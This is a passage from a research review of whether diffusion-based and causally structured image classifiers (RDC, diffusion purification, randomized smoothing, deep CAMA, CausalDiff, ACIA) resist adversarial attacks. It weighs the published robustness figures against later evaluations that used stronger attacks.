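An earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), introduced the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). Before classifying an image, RDC adjusts it slightly to make it more probable under the diffusion model, which may undo an attacker's changes. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, RDC had a robust accuracy of 75.67% against perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The paper also reports ablations of the method.

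| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| RDC: move the image, then use the diffusion classifier | 75.67% |
| Diffusion classifier without moving the image | 35.94% |
| Move the image, then use an ordinary classifier | 71.68% |
| Same network, trained to predict the class directly | 0% |
| Other generative classifiers | 0% to 8.2% |

Modelling p(x|y) is not enough by itself to make a classifier robust, since the other generative classifiers did little or no better than the directly trained network. That network scored 0%, so RDC's architecture cannot explain its robustness.

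Comparing the first and third rows is the closest test of the generative direction, because both classifiers move the image first. Replacing the ordinary classifier with the diffusion classifier adds only four percentage points (about 20 of the 512 images), roughly the margin of error on either figure. Without the moving step, the diffusion classifier leads the directly trained network by 36 points. Scoring images by class may therefore provide real protection, but moving the image first makes most of it redundant.

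The moving step uses the diffusion model's estimate of p(x), the distribution of all images, and requires no information about how each class produces them. A similar step could help in a causal task if an attacker had falsified the recorded input. For example, Roy and colleagues' improved model of Burgers' equation included a layer that filters the input. So the benefit of moving the image is weak evidence for the causal explanation.

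### Gradients that are hard to compute

RDC's reported robust accuracy could be too high if the attacks on it were weak. An attacker can compute the gradient of the plain diffusion classifier one noise level at a time, because its score is a sum of separate errors. The moving step is harder to attack because it makes a series of gradient-based adjustments, and the attacker has to calculate how a change to the image affects all of those gradients. RDC's developers tested attacks with exact gradients only on a version that makes a single adjustment.

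The history of a related defence, diffusion-based purification, is a reason for caution. Purification adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Computing exact gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used approximations. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found flaws in the original attack on DiffPure, a well-known purifier, and argues that their improved attacks were still too weak. In its tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.16% with 100 noising steps and 49.02% with 150, again with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The extra noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

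Randomness accounts for part of the apparent robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the defence's success mainly to randomness and less to removing the attacker's changes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which robust accuracy was only 16.8% when the randomness was controlled.

*DiffBreak* (2024) attributes purification's reputation to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each altered image only once, although an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. The defence collapsed when both problems were corrected. *DiffBreak* also proves that gradient-based attacks mostly target the diffusion model rather than the classifier behind it, and make the purifier produce misleading images.

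Evaluators can now compute exact gradients using gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed, though this takes longer. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, 2026) used this technique and found weaknesses in purification that approximate gradients had missed. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. The paper instead uses 200 steps of PGD and averages each gradient over 20 random runs.

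These results concern purification, and no one seems to have independently attacked RDC using exact gradients through every adjustment, so the current figure is its developers' own 75.67%. The moving step resembles purification and accounts for about 40 points of that figure, so a stronger attack might remove much of the advantage. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness among the strengths of diffusion classifiers, but notes that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training.

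### Averaging over noise

A diffusion classifier combines results from many noisy copies of an image, and such averaging can make any classifier more robust. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies and the most common answer wins. Small changes to the original image can shift the vote only gradually, so one can calculate an L2 distance within which the answer cannot change:

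R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the winning class's share of the vote, p₂ is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and the shares are 95% and 5%, R is about 0.41. Evaluators estimate the shares from a sample and allow for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

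The formula is the same for discriminative and generative classifiers, so the generative direction can help only by labelling the noisy copies more accurately. To test this, Chen and colleagues adapted the diffusion classifier to noisy images and compared it with other smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, using 512 images for their own methods. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated size.

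| Classifier that labels the noisy copies | L2 size 0.25 | L2 size 0.75 | L2 size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then ordinary classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 73.8% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then ordinary classifier (DensePure) | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then plain diffusion classifier | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
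| Diffusion classifier adapted to noisy images | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

Averaging alone gives an ordinary network substantial certified robustness. The adapted diffusion classifier beats the better of the two systems that pair a denoiser with an ordinary classifier by 5.6 points at the smallest size, but by only 0.8 at the largest. The plain diffusion classifier does no better than the ordinary classifiers when it is placed after a denoiser. The comparison is inexact because the two systems with ordinary classifiers used extra training data. Chen and colleagues also used only a tenth as many noisy copies as the other methods, which puts their classifiers at a disadvantage, especially at larger sizes.

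They proved a weaker guarantee for the plain diffusion classifier, without the vote. The proof limits how quickly a class's probability can change as the input changes, using the facts that the network's estimates have pixel values between 0 and 1 and that Gaussian noise blurs its response to the input. It does not assume that the network models images accurately or that classes cause images. The guarantee covered changes of up to 0.156 on average, and it can never exceed 0.39.

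None of these guarantees covers RDC's test, in which changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.74. No published comparison seems to isolate how much noise averaging contributes to the plain diffusion classifier's 35.94% robust accuracy. One could test this by averaging an ordinary classifier's outputs over the same noise levels and attacking both classifiers with exact gradients.

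A comparison of older models does address averaging. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) cites Li and colleagues' finding that deep Bayes classifiers were more robust than Bayesian neural networks. Both kinds of model average over random draws, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the generative direction. But Tramèr and colleagues later found that the evaluation behind this evidence was too weak for GBZ.

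### Computation and learned features

Diffusion classifiers also require a lot of computation. To certify one CIFAR-10 image, Chen and colleagues tested 10,000 noisy copies against ten classes at up to 1,000 noise levels. That comes to as many as 100 million runs of the network, although they give a figure ten times higher. This much computation may explain why evaluations use only a few hundred images, and it also limits how many steps an attacker can run.

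One comparison isolates the effect of computation on certified accuracy. Reducing the number of noise levels from 1,000 to 100 cut computation by 90% but lowered certified accuracy only from 82.2% to 80.7% for perturbations of size 0.25, and from 38.2% to 35.2% for perturbations of size 1. Heavy computation is therefore not the main source of the guarantee. A similar test for attacks on RDC would increase the attacker's computing budget until robust accuracy stopped falling, but no such test seems to be available.

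The training task may matter more than the way the model classifies. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) feeds a diffusion model's internal features to a small ordinary classifier, which predicts the class directly. This classifier can be robust without adversarial training, even though it never compares p(x|y) between classes. RDC's network, by contrast, had no robustness when trained only to predict classes. Learning to remove noise may therefore produce features that are harder to attack, whichever direction the final classifier uses.

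### Models built on a causal graph

A diffusion classifier models p(x|y) but does not represent the separate causes of an image. Zhang and colleagues designed a generative classifier, deep CAMA, that represents them. In its causal graph, the class y, hidden factors z such as handwriting style, and manipulations m such as shifting the digit sideways together produce an image x. Zhang and colleagues cite Schölkopf's work on anticausal learning and describe their model as following the mechanism from class to image.

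Training on unaltered images sets m to zero, written do(m = 0). Fine-tuning on manipulated images can then adjust the parts of the model that depend on m, without labels, and leave the parts for y and z unchanged. Adapting to horizontal shifts did not make the model worse at handling vertical ones, whereas training an ordinary network on one kind of shift could make it worse at the other.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deep CAMA with PGD and a one-step gradient attack. On digits, it was much more accurate under attack than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. On aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, deep CAMA was 88.85% accurate before any attack and an ordinary network was 95.60% accurate. Deep CAMA was again more robust, but fine-tuning usually added only 5 to 8 percentage points and did not help against PGD with a limit of 0.2.

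The gains from fine-tuning are weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the same altered images, which they had created beforehand, so the alterations were not designed to defeat the fine-tuned model. In the attack experiments, they also fine-tuned the model on the entire set of altered test images, which a deployed classifier might never see together. They acknowledge that their design excludes gradient-based attacks, because an attacker using one chooses each alteration according to the image's class and the model's weaknesses, and m depends on neither in their graph.

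Zhang and colleagues tested the causal graph more directly on 1,000 simulated examples in which the label's causes, effects and co-parents were known. When they shifted the co-parents and let the effects change in response, an ordinary network lost much of its accuracy while deep CAMA remained robust. They then gave deep CAMA a wrong graph by swapping effects with co-parents. Swapping one pair made little difference, but swapping more made the model much less robust. The correct causal structure therefore helped in this simulation, though the main tests shifted whole variables by large amounts.

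Even here, the advantage comes from learning. A discriminative network that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would give the same answers as a perfect generative model, because Bayes' rule recovers p(y|x) from the generative model. The graph helps a model trained on a few hundred examples get closer to that ideal.

*CausalDiff* (2024) combines a causal graph with a diffusion model. It separates the factors that depend on the class from other factors that affect the image, so that the classifier can ignore the latter. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.23% on unaltered images and averaged 86.39% across several kinds of attack it had not trained on, about four points above the best competing defence. Its accuracy under L∞ attacks was 83.01%. The average across the unseen attacks was 56.25% on CIFAR-100 and 81.79% on German traffic signs.

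In a simpler experiment on artificial data, *CausalDiff* compares generative and discriminative models that first infer a hidden code and then predict the class from it. An attack moved the generative model's code by 0.06 and the discriminative model's by 1.15. The two codes may use different scales, so these distances are hard to compare, but the generative model's class output also changed less, by 0.27 against 0.81. This supports prediction 4 in a controlled setting. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret, because CausalDiff combines a diffusion model, a causal graph and a special inference procedure. Isolating the graph's effect would require comparing CausalDiff with an otherwise identical model that did not separate the two sets of factors, under an attack with exact gradients.

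### A conjecture about anticausal representations

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* conjectures that faithfully modelling how labels produce features makes a model robust. This is consistent with Schölkopf's hypothesis, because "anticausal" describes the task in both cases. The conjecture is a version of prediction 4, since it proposes much the same remedy as Schölkopf, modelling the mechanism from cause to effect. The paper also states that changing an image does not change its label, which agrees with p(y|do(x)) = p(y).

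Behnam and Wang developed ACIA, a method for data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The first stage learns features that reflect both the label and the environment. The second keeps only what is stable across environments for a given label. ACIA reached 84.40% accuracy on Camelyon17, a set of medical images, compared with 65.5% for the best previous method. It was about 99% accurate on two sets of modified digits.

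Behnam and Wang's main experiments measure accuracy and stability across environments, and their main results include no adversarial attacks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* likewise found advantages for generative classifiers under realistic distribution shifts, which are not designed to fool a classifier.

Random corruption is also easier to withstand than an attack. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) found that diffusion classifiers stayed accurate when noise or blur degraded photographs of faces, although discriminative models did slightly better when the damage was mild. Diffusion models learn to remove noise, so this result is not surprising.

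ACIA may not even have the protection that prediction 4 attributes to generative classifiers. Its training accounts for how labels produce images, but at test time it passes an image through two learned encoders and then predicts the label. An attacker could compute gradients through the whole sequence.
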